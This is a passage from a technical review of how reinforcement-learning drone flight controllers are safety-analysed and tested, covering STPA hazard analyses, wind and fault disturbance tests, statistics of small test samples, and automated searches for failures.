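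*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical flight test in which an RL policy would fly a full-size aircraft into formation behind another. A monitor would change the policy's commands if they threatened a collision or would take the aircraft out of its permitted area. A second monitor would hand control to a safety pilot if the aircraft left a restricted part of its flight envelope.

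Hobbs and colleagues treated the network as one box in the control structure, without trying to explain its decisions, and placed the main safety requirements on the monitor that filters its commands. The monitor must correct dangerous commands, keep its own manoeuvres within the aircraft's limits, and act only when necessary. If the monitor fails, the aircraft must switch control to the pilot. The designers still have to choose acceptable rates of missed dangers and false alarms, and how much delay and sensor noise the monitor must tolerate.

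The exercise changed the design before anyone built it. The researchers found that the crew needed more feedback from the network and the monitor. They also added a check that each test begins far enough from the other aircraft and the boundary for the monitor to prevent a violation. This approach suits drones because it works with any network, but it relies on an onboard pilot to take over as a last resort, and a delivery drone has none.

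| Analysis | Source of the commands | Hazards | How the researchers checked the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plioutsias and colleagues | A person with a remote control | 3 | Manuals of 19 drones |
| Hobbs and colleagues | An RL policy with monitors and a safety pilot | 6 | No flights; a planning study |
| Banik and colleagues | A conventional autopilot | 6 | No tests yet |
| Senczyszyn and colleagues | An RL policy | 3 | Simulated flights past obstacles |

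### How much depends on the analyst

All four lists include some form of lost control, but they differ in ways that the aircraft alone do not explain. None of the three analyses that cover landing lists a touchdown that is too fast or too tilted as a separate hazard, although Senczyszyn and colleagues elsewhere in their paper suggest a penalty for fast touchdowns. Plioutsias and colleagues' table has entries for commands given wrongly or not given, but none for commands with the wrong timing or duration. Analysts still have to identify the dangers that the four forms prompt them to look for.

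Thomas reports direct evidence of such omissions. He developed a stricter procedure for building loss scenarios, with set wording for each fault location, and says that every application so far has identified critical scenarios that people had previously overlooked. He also lists less dependence on the individual analyst as an advantage. Thomas is assessing his own procedure, however, and finding more scenarios does not show how many remain. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that RL-STPA cannot guarantee finding them all.

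STPA does not rank its results, so analysts with a long list must also decide what to fix first. In *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA*, El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues (2025) found 318 unsafe control actions in electric air taxi operations. They ranked these by the severity of the loss, the controller's influence and expert scores, and marked 110 as high priority.

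The severity scale came from workshops with a regulator, an air traffic service, an aircraft operator and a company that runs landing sites. Deaths and serious injuries score highest, but a serious loss of customer satisfaction scores 12 points, more than the 10 for minor injuries. People who live under the flight path might have chosen differently. El Badaoui and colleagues varied the expert scores at random many times in a simulation to reduce the effect of individual opinions. This can show whether small disagreements would change the ranking, but it cannot correct a view that all the experts share or show how often an unsafe action will happen.

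The analysis deliberately omits probabilities. Plioutsias and colleagues argue that an analyst can calculate the probability of an accident in a complex system only by leaving out important causes that have no meaningful probability, such as software errors and poor management. The Mars Polar Lander crash supports their argument, since a one-in-a-billion figure for sensor failure would have had no bearing on it. But an operator still has to decide whether a drone is safe enough to fly over a street, and can't do so from a list of possible accidents alone.

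RL-STPA's experiments are meant to supply some of the missing numbers. Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that their policy is safe to deploy near obstacles like those in training, in winds of up to 4.5 m/s. At 4.5 m/s, the policy succeeded in 95% of flights. The analysis treats every unsafe control action as leading to its hazard, so a failure in one flight out of 20 is hard to reconcile with calling the policy safe. The researchers had set a minimum distance from obstacles but no maximum failure rate.

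## Tests with wind, sensor noise and other disturbances

The 4.5 m/s wind limit for the forest-delivery drone came from a disturbance test, in which a tester repeats a task while increasing the wind, noise, delay or another condition step by step. Such a test can show when a controller begins to fail, but cannot by itself show whether a better controller would have succeeded or whether the aircraft had reached its physical limits.

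### The forest-delivery drone in wind

Senczyszyn and colleagues trained the drone's policy for 20 million time steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an RL algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. In the test, the simulated Crazyflie started at a fixed distance from a tree and had to fly past it to a point the same distance away on the other side.

The researchers flew 20 episodes in still air and 20 in a 9 m/s wind. The paper gives no count for the other wind speeds, but all its success rates are multiples of 5%, which is consistent with 20 flights at each speed, so the table is based on that assumption. The last column gives the two-sided 95% confidence interval for each true success rate.

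| Wind speed | Successful flights | Compatible true success rates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 20 (100%) | 83% to 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 20 of 20 (100%) | 83% to 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 19 of 20 (95%) | 75% to 99.9% |
| 9 m/s | 11 of 20 (55%) | 32% to 77% |
| 18 m/s | 8 of 20 (40%) | 19% to 64% |

In 4.5 m/s wind, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 25%, so the test is weak evidence that the policy is safe in such wind. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 flights in the same wind without a failure.

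The drop from 19 successes at 4.5 m/s to 11 at 9 m/s is unlikely to be due to chance. If the true success rates were equal, a gap at least that large would appear in less than 1% of such tests. A gap at least as large as the one between 11 successes at 9 m/s and 8 at 18 m/s would appear in about half of them, so the results do not show that 18 m/s was harder than 9 m/s.

The policy succeeded in 18 of 20 flights past a cluster of three trees, also in still air. This is weak evidence that clusters are harder than single trees, because if they were equally hard, both of the failures in the 40 flights would happen near the cluster about a quarter of the time. The separation results are more worrying, because the drone broke the 0.25 m limit several times near the cluster, as it had near the single tree. The paper does not report how close it came.

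The success rate in winds between 4.5 and 9 m/s is unknown. It could hold until 8 m/s or fall sharply at 5. Learned controllers can fail suddenly as conditions worsen. *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots* (2026) gave a policy increasingly wrong figures for its aircraft's mass and motor response. The policy tolerated moderate errors, but its performance dropped when the errors grew larger. Testing a few more wind speeds between 4.5 and 9 m/s would have been more useful to an operator than the test at 18 m/s.

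The paper does not name the simulator or the wind model, so readers cannot tell whether the wind was steady or gusty, or which direction it came from. The direction matters because a crosswind could push the drone towards the trunk, while a tailwind could carry it past.

### Conflicting accounts and missing results

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025) presented what appears to be the same experiment in slides titled *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, about six months before the wind results reached a wider audience.

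The September 2025 slides give the same success rates as the paper (100%, 90% and 55%), but their captions contradict it. According to the slides, the drone kept the minimum separation in the still-air baseline, while the paper reports that it did not. The slides also label the 55% result "heavy wind", but the paper calls that wind speed, 9 m/s, "medium" and uses "heavy" only for 18 m/s. The team may have remeasured separation or renamed its wind levels, but neither document explains the differences.

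The slides also report that adding wind to the training raised success from 55% to 95%, a result that the paper leaves out. If each figure came from 20 flights, the improvement is too large to attribute to chance. However, the slides do not give the number of flights or the wind speed, or report whether the retrained policy kept its distance from the tree.

The paper's retraining had a separate stage for each wind level in the test, so a 95% score at one of those levels would not show how the policy handles unfamiliar wind. A tester could check this by keeping some conditions out of training, such as a 7 m/s wind or a gust from a new direction. The tester would also have to repeat the still-air flights, since extra training in one condition can make a policy worse in another.

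Flights of real fixed-wing aircraft support training policies with wind. *Reinforcement learning for a perched landing in the presence of wind*, by Fletcher, Clarke and colleagues, reports that an earlier policy for an agile landing manoeuvre generalised poorly to real conditions, especially wind. They then added steady wind and turbulence to its training. A related thesis, *application of reinforcement learning to the flight control*, reports that policies trained with atmospheric disturbances ended real test flights closer to the intended final state.

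### Policy failure or physical limit

Flying the same aircraft through the same conditions with a well-understood reference controller can help explain a policy's failure. If the reference controller succeeds, the conditions were flyable and the policy is at fault. If it also fails, the aircraft may have reached its limits, or both controllers may be poor.

In *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, Huang (2026) made this comparison in simulation. A 27 g Crazyflie and a 0.83 kg racing drone had to hover 1 m above the ground in wind. A flight counted as a crash if the drone hit the ground, tilted more than 60 degrees or left the permitted area. One reference was a geometric controller, a fixed control law that calculates the thrust and tilt needed to correct errors in position and velocity. Huang tuned it once for each drone in still air.

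In turbulent 8 m/s wind, the PPO policies crashed the Crazyflie in 36% to 58% of flights, while the geometric controller crashed it in 0% to 10%, so most of the policies' crashes were avoidable. Every controller failed at 12 m/s, which Huang attributes to the drone's top speed of 8.3 m/s.

The thrust needed at each wind speed gives a more detailed explanation. Huang estimates that an 8 m/s wind accelerates the Crazyflie by roughly 8 m/s². In the simulator, this push grows in proportion to both airspeed and rotor speed. Let T be the thrust divided by the drone's weight, so that the rotors spin √T times as fast as in a still-air hover. If the 8 m/s² applies at hovering rotor speed, holding position in a wind of w m/s requires

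T² = 1 + (w / 9.81)² × T

The 1 is the vertical part of the thrust, which supports the weight, and the last term is the square of the horizontal part, which resists the wind. The Crazyflie's maximum T is 2.25.

| Steady wind | Thrust needed, as a multiple of weight | Tilt needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 m/s | 1.1 | 26° |
| 8 m/s | 1.4 | 44° |
| 9 m/s | 1.5 | 48° |
| 12 m/s | 2.0 | 60° |
| 18 m/s | 3.6 | Not possible |

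These figures rest on a rough estimate of the wind's push, but they suggest that the Crazyflie could just hold its position in a steady 12 m/s wind, with little thrust left for turbulence. It would have to tilt by about 60 degrees to do so, and the test counts anything steeper as a crash. The scoring rule may therefore have contributed to the total failure at 12 m/s, along with the motors' limited thrust.

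No controller could hold a Crazyflie in place in an 18 m/s wind, because even flying into the wind at its listed top speed, it would drift backwards at nearly 10 m/s. The 40% success rate at that wind speed in the forest-delivery test is therefore surprising. A tailwind might have carried the drone past the tree, or the simulated wind might have pushed it less than real wind would. The simulated drone might also have been more powerful than a real Crazyflie, since its operating rules allowed speeds of up to 15 m/s. Without the wind model, a reader cannot choose between these explanations, and the result is weak evidence of how a real Crazyflie would perform.

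The failures at 9 m/s look more like they were caused by the policy. Holding position in that wind takes about two-thirds of the available thrust, and the geometric controller rarely crashed at 8 m/s. If the slides' "heavy wind" was also 9 m/s, the retrained policy's 95% also suggests that the original policy was the cause. The comparison is imperfect because hovering is easier than flying round a tree. Flying the geometric controller past the same tree in the same recorded wind would show whether the policy caused the failures.

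### When the reference is a poor controller

Huang's second reference controller shows how a poor choice of reference can mislead a tester. It was a PID controller, which corrects errors using their present size, accumulated total and rate of change. Its settings came from the 27-gram Crazyflie, and Huang did not retune them for the racing drone, which is 30 times as heavy. With this controller, the racing drone crashed about 0.2 seconds into every windy test, even at a wind speed of 4 m/s. The geometric controller flew the same drone in winds of up to 12 m/s without crashing, but a tester who had used only the PID controller might have concluded that the drone cannot fly in a light breeze.

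The racing drone's results also show why a disturbance test needs flights without disturbance. The policy trained in still air crashed in 6% of flights in still air and in 6% to 10% of flights in the four kinds of wind at 8 m/s. In all 6,750 test flights by learned policies, the total thrust never reached its limit. These crashes came from the policies themselves, but a tester who had flown only in wind would probably have attributed them to the conditions.

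A learned policy can also look better than it is when it is compared with a weak controller. *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (Al Tasim and Sun, 2026) tested a conventional controller and a PPO policy that received a wind estimate in the same simulated turbulence. In winds of 4 to 12 m/s, the policy's average horizontal error was 48% smaller than the conventional controller's. At 13 to 15 m/s, beyond the policy's training range, its performance declined gradually, while the conventional controller failed badly.

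The drone had more than enough thrust to withstand those winds. By the paper's drag figures, a steady 15 m/s wind pushes the 2.59 kg drone with a force of about a fifth of its weight, which a 12-degree tilt would balance. The drone can produce 2.5 times its hovering thrust, and the conventional controller can tilt it by up to 35 degrees. Flying into the wind takes more thrust and tilt, but the failure probably came from the controller, which has no integral term to gradually build up a correction for a steady push. The test is good evidence that the policy handles wind better than this particular controller.

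To judge the policy's decisions, the reference controller also needs the same information as the policy. A controller given the position of every tree can show that a route is flyable, but not that a drone with one forward-facing camera could have found it.

### Realistic wind and simple gusts

A tester also has to choose what kind of wind to simulate. Huang trained policies at five levels of realism and tested each policy at all five: still air, single smooth gusts, random turbulence, turbulence with added vortices, and a detailed simulation of airflow near the ground. Training with single gusts takes by far the least computation of the four levels that include wind, and Huang concludes that it ranked first in every test.

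The paper's crash figures for the racing drone do not support this. The gust-trained policies crashed once in 50 flights in each of the three more realistic winds, while the vortex-trained policies did not crash in those winds. On the Crazyflie at 8 m/s, the policies trained in still air had the lowest crash rate in turbulence, at 36%, and the vortex-trained policies had the highest. A difference of one crash in 50 is too small to be meaningful, so the results support only the weaker conclusion that training in the winds that take more computation to simulate brought no measurable benefit on these two drones.

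Even the most detailed wind model in this comparison applied force only at the drone's centre of mass, so it could push the drone but not twist it, whereas real gusts often twist a drone by hitting one side harder than the other. The drones also hovered in open air, so the results may not apply to flight beside a wall or between trees, where obstacles change the wind.

### Suites that raise the load until something fails

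Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025) automated this kind of testing in *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control*. Their software raises a disturbance in steps until a controller's success rate falls to a chosen level, such as 10%, or the disturbance reaches a set maximum. It can vary wind, payload, external forces and torques, motor strength, and errors in the controller's model of the aircraft. A separate test measures how much delay a controller can tolerate.

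Only one of the suite's seven controllers, xadap, is learned. It handles the inner loop, while a conventional geometric controller sets the desired thrust and rotation. The published wind test used three conventional controllers and did not include xadap. Gusts increased from 0 to 5 m/s in steps of 1 m/s, with 100 trials. All three controllers kept a 100% success rate, although their errors grew, so the test did not show how much wind would make any of them fail.

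Those scores are perfect partly because a flight fails only if the drone strays more than 5 m from its intended position. A drone that drifted 4 m off course would pass, although in a street it could hit a house. The suite lets users change the path and many other settings, and a delivery company would need a limit closer to the width of the gaps its drones fly through.

Xadap kept a high success rate throughout the payload test, which raised the maximum load in steps from zero to twice the drone's own weight. An adaptive conventional controller did too, while a controller that could not adapt got much worse. The drone is unusually powerful, and its listed motor data imply a thrust-to-weight ratio of about 4.2 without a load and 1.4 with the heaviest one, so it could hover even with that load. The load in each flight was random, up to the maximum for that step. If light and heavy loads were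 equally likely, half of the flights at the last step carried less than the drone's own weight, and their successes could hide failures with the heaviest loads.

In the delay test, the geometric controller completed a circular path with a delay of 60 milliseconds and failed at 70. Zhang and colleagues caution that this limit depends on the path, the controller and the permitted error. In Kaufmann and colleagues' hovering and racing tests, the limit also depended on the path.

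### Weak motors and tired batteries

Researchers have put learned policies through harder tests with damaged motors. *MAVEN* (2026) simulated a 330-gram drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 3.5 and reduced the thrust of one rotor by up to 60%. A policy trained with thrust losses of 0% to 50% succeeded in more than 96% of flights at losses up to 45%. At 60%, its success rate fell to 31%.

The 60% loss removes much of the flight envelope. The drone needs about equal thrust from all four rotors to fly without tipping over or spinning, so the weakest rotor sets the limit. The usable thrust-to-weight ratio falls from 3.5 to about 1.9 at a 45% loss, and to 1.4 at 60%. However, the reduced thrust does not explain most of the failures. The paper's own method, which trains a policy to adapt to the aircraft's current behaviour, succeeded in over 70% of trials with the same 60% loss. At least 70%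 of the trials were therefore flyable, and the first policy failed in more than half of those.

Losing a propeller changes what a controller can achieve. Habib, Maqsood and ud Din (2025), in *Fault Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers in simulation to keep a drone at its original height on three propellers, with no limits on its orientation or sideways position. This goal is sensible for saving the drone and its payload over an empty field, but over a pavement, a drone that holds its height while it spins and drifts could still hit someone. An evaluator would therefore have to score where the drone goes as well as how long it stays up.

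A low battery is a more ordinary problem, and the test suite by Zhang and colleagues represents it only loosely. They give battery depletion as one reason for varying motor strength, but the software changes each motor separately and is as likely to strengthen it as weaken it, whereas a draining battery weakens all four together. A closer test would lower all four motors' maximum thrust by 5%, 10% and 15%, and repeat a demanding manoeuvre, such as an aborted landing, at each level. This would require changing only one number in the simulator.

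Some disturbance tests have used real aircraft. *RAPTOR* (2025) describes a learned policy that flew outdoors in a wind of about 7 m/s with gusts of up to 10 m/s, and controlled a drone with four different propellers. In another test, the researchers hit a hovering drone from below with a tool. It tilted by more than 90 degrees and lost height, but recovered. This is evidence that the policy can handle states far from level flight, but a delivery drone half a metre above a doorstep would have little height to lose while recovering.

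### Sensor noise and sensor faults

Testers often imitate a poor sensor by adding random noise to each reading. Senczyszyn and colleagues specify noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.5 in their method, but do not give units. If the unit is metres, the largest setting is twice the minimum separation from obstacles. Their published results include no tests with noise.

Independent random errors are comparatively easy to handle because a policy or filter can average them out. The mean of 25 such readings has one-fifth the error of a single reading, but averaging does not reduce a constant offset. Al Tasim and Sun's simulator therefore gives most of its sensors a slowly drifting offset as well as random noise. Its satellite positioning has a random error of 0.7 m, which is larger than the 0.5 m margin the forest-delivery drone had for leaving its parcel. A policy could pass a test with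 random noise alone and still fly into a door frame when a sensor drifts.

Sensors can also fail in ways that neither model covers. Zhao and colleagues blame a performance gap in their fall-recovery work mainly on the drone's optical-flow sensor, which estimates motion from images of the ground and can be highly unreliable in some real conditions. A tester could simulate such failures by freezing the sensor's reading, setting it to zero or reversing its sign for half a second during a manoeuvre.

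### Combined disturbances

Most of these tests change one condition at a time, and a drone that passes all of them can still fail when the conditions occur together. For example, a drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 1.5 might carry a load equal to a quarter of its weight, lose 10% of its maximum thrust to a weakened battery, and face a wind that pushes with a force of 0.6 times its empty weight. The table shows how much of its available thrust it needs just to stay in place.

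| Condition | Share of available thrust needed |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Low battery | 74% |
| Wind | 78% |
| Load | 83% |
| Low battery and wind | 86% |
| Load and wind | 92% |
| Load and low battery | 93% |
| Load, low battery and wind | 103% |

The drone has more thrust than it needs to handle each disturbance alone or any two together, but no controller can hold it in place against all three. A policy may fail before that limit, because it also needs thrust for steering. A delivery company's drone could face all three at the end of a long outward flight on a windy day.

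Disturbances can also interact through timing. A delay that is harmless in still air can matter in gusts, because the wind has changed by the time the policy corrects for it. Testing delay and wind separately would not reveal this.

*Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026), a paper on drone landing, reports that combined disturbances raised failure rates by up to 60% when training had not prepared the policy for them. It is unclear from the abstract whether this means 60 percentage points or a relative increase. A failure rate of 5% would become 65% in the first case and 8% in the second.

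The forest-delivery tests included the three-tree cluster only in still air, and wind only with a single tree. The paper's 4.5 m/s wind limit applies to obstacles like those in training, so an operator whose route passes a clump of trees has no test result for ordinary breezy conditions.

### The cost of testing every combination

A full grid tests every combination of disturbance levels. Six disturbances at five levels each give 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. Testing each combination 20 times takes 312,500 flights. At 30 seconds per flight, that is about 2,600 hours, or 108 days of continuous flying.

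No team could do this with a real drone. A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than real time could finish in under three hours, but simulators that produce realistic camera images are usually much slower. The total also grows quickly as conditions are added. The RL-STPA method names eight conditions to vary, including fog, blocked sensors and moving obstacles. Testing every combination at five levels each would take about 7.8 million flights, and the developer would have to repeat them after every round of retraining.

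Even then, each setting would get only 20 flights, so a controller that fails one flight in seven could still succeed in all 20. Five levels would also leave wide gaps, such as the one between 4.5 and 9 m/s.

Testing one disturbance at a time takes far fewer flights. One setting without any disturbance and four higher levels for each of the six make 25 settings, or 500 flights at 20 flights each. With the same number of flights, a tester can instead use 25 settings in which every level of each disturbance occurs once with every level of each of the others. This design covers all the pairs but only a fifth of the three-way combinations, so it could easily miss the overloaded drone with a weak battery in wind. It also makes failures harder to explain, because several conditions change at once. The tester would have to repeat a failed flight with one disturbance removed at a time, and fly a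 reference controller to check that the setting was flyable.

Al Tasim and Sun chose their wind conditions by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each condition into as many equal slices as there are flights and uses every slice once. A thousand flights therefore cover a thousand different wind speeds instead of five widely spaced ones. The method works well for finding broad regions of failure but can miss narrow ones. If failures occur only when three particular disturbances are all in the worst fifth of their ranges, about 8 of the 1,000 flights will test that combination. If all six disturbances must be in their worst fifth, there is only about a 6% chance that even one flight will. A tester or an automated search can raise that chance by using early results to choose later flights.

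## Automated search for failures

An automated search uses the results of earlier simulated flights to choose the next one, so it can find a rare failure in far fewer flights than a grid test. *Gimitest* (2026) describes the aim for an RL policy as finding starting states, settings or other inputs for which the policy fails at its task. Two projects, the UAV Testing Competition and SaFUZZ, have published detailed results for drones. Both tested software built on PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, but neither tested an RL policy.

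### Searching for the closest approach

A search needs a measurement that gets steadily worse as a flight becomes more dangerous. For a drone among obstacles, the usual choice is the closest approach:

D(x) = minimum over t of d(t, x)

Here x is a list of numbers that defines the test, such as the position, size and rotation of each obstacle, and d(t, x) is the drone's distance from the nearest obstacle at time t. The program searches for the x that minimizes D.

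The simplest method is hill climbing. Suppose the drone clears a box by 2.4 m. The program moves the box half a metre and repeats the flight. If the drone now clears the box by only 1.9 m, the program keeps the new position and tries another small change. A pass/fail result could not guide this search, because the drone passed both times. Hill climbing can get stuck when every small change makes the flight safer, even if a very different arrangement would cause a crash. Evolutionary algorithms reduce this risk by keeping many tests at once and altering or combining the most dangerous ones.

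The measurement also determines which failures the program can find. A program that minimises distance to obstacles does not search for hard touchdowns or missions that run out of time. For a landing policy, the tester could have the program maximise vertical speed or tilt at contact instead.

Randomness in the simulator complicates the search. In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025) used an evolutionary search to produce about 5,000 simulated PX4 flights, and report that borderline tests can pass in some runs and fail in others. If a test causes a crash 30% of the time, a single run misses the crash 70% of the time, and five runs all miss it 17% of the time. A search that keeps the worst flights can also overestimate how dangerous a test is, because some of those flights were merely unlucky. Repeating each selected test reduces both errors.

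### The UAV Testing Competition

Since 2024, researchers have entered search programs in a competition to find dangerous obstacle arrangements for the same simulated drone. The drone runs PX4-Avoidance, an add-on to PX4 that detects obstacles with a camera and routes the drone around them with a hand-written planner.

*SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues, 2024) describes the first edition. For each mission, a program could run 200 simulations of up to 500 seconds each and place up to four boxes. The boxes had to be taller than the drone's flight height and fit inside a 70 by 40 m area, and they could not block the route completely. The organisers simulated each scored test five times and awarded points for each run based on how close the drone came to a box.

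| Closest approach | Points |
|---|---|
| Under 0.25 m | 5 |
| 0.25 m to under 1 m | 2 |
| 1 m to under 1.5 m | 1 |
| 1.5 m or more | 0 |

The score for a test was

score = 10 × average points / (number of boxes² × flight time in minutes)

The scoring favours short flights with few boxes. A two-minute flight that always ends in a crash scores 6.25 with two boxes and 2.8 with three. Simple tests are useful to developers because they are easier to explain and to rebuild with real obstacles. The organisers also reduced a program's total if its tests produced nearly identical flight paths, since a developer learns little more from 20 versions of one crash than from the first.

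Six programs competed against an existing search method in 2024. The winner, WOGAN-UAV, used a neural network that learns to generate dangerous arrangements of boxes, and scored 53.7 points over six missions. TUMB, which added boxes one at a time, scored 52.0.

A search that finds no failures is weak evidence that a controller is safe. On one mission, CAMBA, which finished third overall, submitted 33 tests and scored zero. DeepHyperion-UAV had the same simulation budget and submitted only 10 tests, but it found dangerous arrangements and had the highest score. A developer who had used only CAMBA might have wrongly concluded that the drone could fly this route safely.

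Simulation takes up most of the time in an automated search. Shrinah and Eder (2025) report in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* that one test can take several minutes. At three minutes each, 200 tests take 10 hours. Their program, which won the 2025 competition, first estimated each flight with a simplified simulator that ran about ten times as fast, then used the full simulator only for tests that looked dangerous.

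The simplified simulator kept the real route planner but left out the flight controller and the aircraft's physics. It moved the drone in straight lines at up to 3 m/s and slowed it for turns. This works for finding bad routes, but using such a simulator as a filter could discard a test in which the route is fine and the drone lacks the thrust to follow it.

Shrinah and Eder also used their knowledge of the planner. They placed one box across the route so that the drone would go round its shorter side, and a second box at right angles just beyond it. This forced the drone into an S-shaped path close to both boxes. A tester could not plan this layout for an RL policy in the same way, because the policy's network contains no readable rule for choosing a side.

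### A neural network that predicts near misses

Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, replaced the simplified simulator with a surrogate, a small neural network that takes ten numbers, five for each of two boxes, and predicts the drone's closest approach to the boxes in the full simulation. They built it from 2,716 simulated flights along one straight route. For a new mission, the program selects one leg of the route and rotates and shifts it to match the original, so the same network can predict clearances for boxes placed around it. The program then generates many random arrangements of boxes, keeps a varied set with predicted clearances under 1.5 m, and checks these in the full simulator.

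The drone came within 1.5 m of a box in 375 (42%) of 900 full simulations over three missions. It came that close in 265 (about 10%) of 2,716 flights produced by the random generator that supplied the training data. The researchers call all these cases "critical", a term that covers near misses as well as crashes. The comparison is imperfect because the random tests used the straight training route, while the others used the competition missions.

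The saving in simulations depends on reusing the surrogate network. At the random generator's rate, finding 375 critical tests would take about 3,800 simulations. The surrogate method used 900, plus 2,716 for training, about 3,600 in all. Its advantage grows with further missions because they need no new training data. For an RL policy, however, each round of retraining could change how the drone responds to the same boxes, and the developer might have to train a new surrogate.

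The network was also less accurate on unfamiliar routes. Its typical error was 0.50 m on the training route and 0.71 m on a mission that crossed the obstacle area once. On missions that crossed the area two or three times, it was 1.35 and 1.46 m, nearly as large as the 1.5 m threshold. The network had learned from flights that passed the boxes once and could not predict what would happen when the drone came back.

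In Shrinah and colleagues' own re-scoring, their method ranked first under the 2024 and 2025 rules and second under the 2026 rules. In 2026, half the ranking depended on how dangerous the tests were, a quarter on the variety of the obstacles and a quarter on the variety of the flight paths. The method's obstacles were the most varied of the four entries on all three missions, but its flight paths ranked only third or fourth for variety. Many of the 375 critical tests may therefore expose the same weakness.

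The 42% measures how well the program finds dangerous tests and is not an accident rate. The program chose obstacle arrangements that looked dangerous, and a drone might meet these very rarely on ordinary missions. The tests varied only the obstacles, not wind, payload or battery voltage, so they are weak evidence about flight near the aircraft's limits.

### SaFUZZ and the software around the controller

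A drone also needs software to switch between take-off, flight and landing, and to give a person control. In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) tested such software in Drone Response, a search-and-rescue system that runs on PX4. Their tool, SaFUZZ, uses fuzzing, which runs a program with many varied inputs and checks for misbehaviour.

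People still decide what SaFUZZ tests and what counts as a failure. An analyst lists hazards, such as the drone ignoring a pilot who tries to take control. Experts then specify which commands, flight phases, delays and conditions to combine, and write a decision tree that defines the correct response. SaFUZZ picks random combinations within those limits, runs them in simulation and groups the failures. It then runs more tests around each type of failure to find the conditions that cause it.

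SaFUZZ ran 11,160 tests in 248 hours, and 77 failed. The failures fell into 11 types. Seven types were real faults in how the software changed modes, one was a fault in PX4, and three were false alarms caused by an error in the decision tree.

One fault depended on when the pilot requested manual control during take-off. The drone ignored requests made in the first second in all 20 test runs. It ignored 65% of requests made between one and five seconds, and none made later. The developers had not known that the request worked reliably only after PX4 had left its initial take-off mode. A single test six seconds into take-off would have missed the fault.

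The development team had found only one of the seven mode-change faults in 18 months, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights. This is good evidence that SaFUZZ finds faults that ordinary testing misses. The comparison favours SaFUZZ, though, because it targeted mode changes while the team was also building and testing the rest of the system. SaFUZZ was also tested on only one drone system, which the same research group developed.

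Chambers and colleagues then tried six of the faults on a real six-rotor drone and reproduced four. In one, the drone switched rapidly between landing and computer-controlled flight, and nearly crashed before the test pilot took over. The two faults that did not reproduce both involved a geofence, a virtual boundary the drone should not cross, which the researchers say the simulator modeled poorly. A failure found in simulation therefore proves a weakness in the simulated system, but someone still has to reproduce it on the aircraft. Four out of six is compatible with a true reproduction rate anywhere from 22% to 96%, so the result doesn't show how often simulated failures also occur on real drones.

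A drone flown by an RL policy would still need software to change modes. Developers could test that software in the same way, but the tests would not show whether the policy steers around a tree.

### Searches on learned policies

Search programs have found many more failures than random testing in some RL policies for machines other than drones. *DreamTest* (2026) trains ten surrogate models to predict whether a policy will fail, then uses them to propose 50 tests for the real simulator. The table gives the average number of new failures confirmed in the simulator.

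| What the policy controls | DreamTest | Random testing |
|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 14.5 | Fewer than 1 |
| A humanoid robot | 21.5 | At most 4 |
| DonkeyCar, a small self-driving car | 12.2 | Fewer than 1 |

With one surrogate instead of ten, the best results fell to 10.2, 12.7 and 7.7. MDPFuzz, another method of finding failures in such policies, stayed in the same low range as random testing, so a search does not always do better than random testing. *DreamTest* counts failures per simulator test rather than per hour of computing, so its results leave out the time spent training and searching the surrogates.

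These figures do not show how many failures a search would find in a flight policy. A tester would have to give a search program and a random generator the same number of flights with the same policy to measure that. The result would partly depend on how the policy fails. If the drone's clearance shrinks steadily as wind and payload increase, a program can follow that trend to a crash. If the policy flies well until a certain combination of conditions and then suddenly fails, the early flights provide little information about where to search.

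A search program that can choose any wind will tend to choose one in which no drone could fly. The resulting crash doesn't help the policy's developer, so the search needs to favor weaker, more plausible disturbances.

### Failures that are also likely

Lee and Mengshoel (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, present a method of finding the most likely sequence of events that leads to a failure. The program that chooses the disturbances is itself an RL agent. At each step of a simulated flight, it might select a gust or a sensor error, and its reward is higher if that disturbance is common. If the flight ends without a failure, it receives a penalty, which can depend on how close the flight came to one. It therefore looks for the sequence that maximises

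log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(xₙ), given that the drone crashes

where p(xₜ) is the probability of the disturbance at step t. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

Suppose a drone drifts into a wall if the gusts over four seconds add up to four standard deviations above average. One gust of four standard deviations would cause the crash, as would four consecutive gusts of one standard deviation each. If the gusts are independent and normally distributed, the log probability density is 8 lower than in average wind for the single large gust, but only 2 lower for the four small ones. The four small gusts are therefore about 400 (e⁶) times as likely. A tester who only increased the strength of single gusts would miss the more probable accident.

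Lee and Mengshoel also describe a differential version, which finds failures that occur in one system but not in another. They propose it for comparing an updated system with a baseline. It could also help explain crashes near the edge of the flight envelope. If an RL policy crashes in a sequence of gusts but a well-tuned conventional controller does not, the aircraft had enough thrust to survive and the policy was at fault.

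Researchers have used adaptive stress testing on several kinds of vehicle. Lee and Mengshoel searched for near mid-air collisions in a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, looked for inconsistencies in the paths that an aircraft's navigation computer predicts. Their method found more failures than the baseline methods did, and those failures were more likely to occur.

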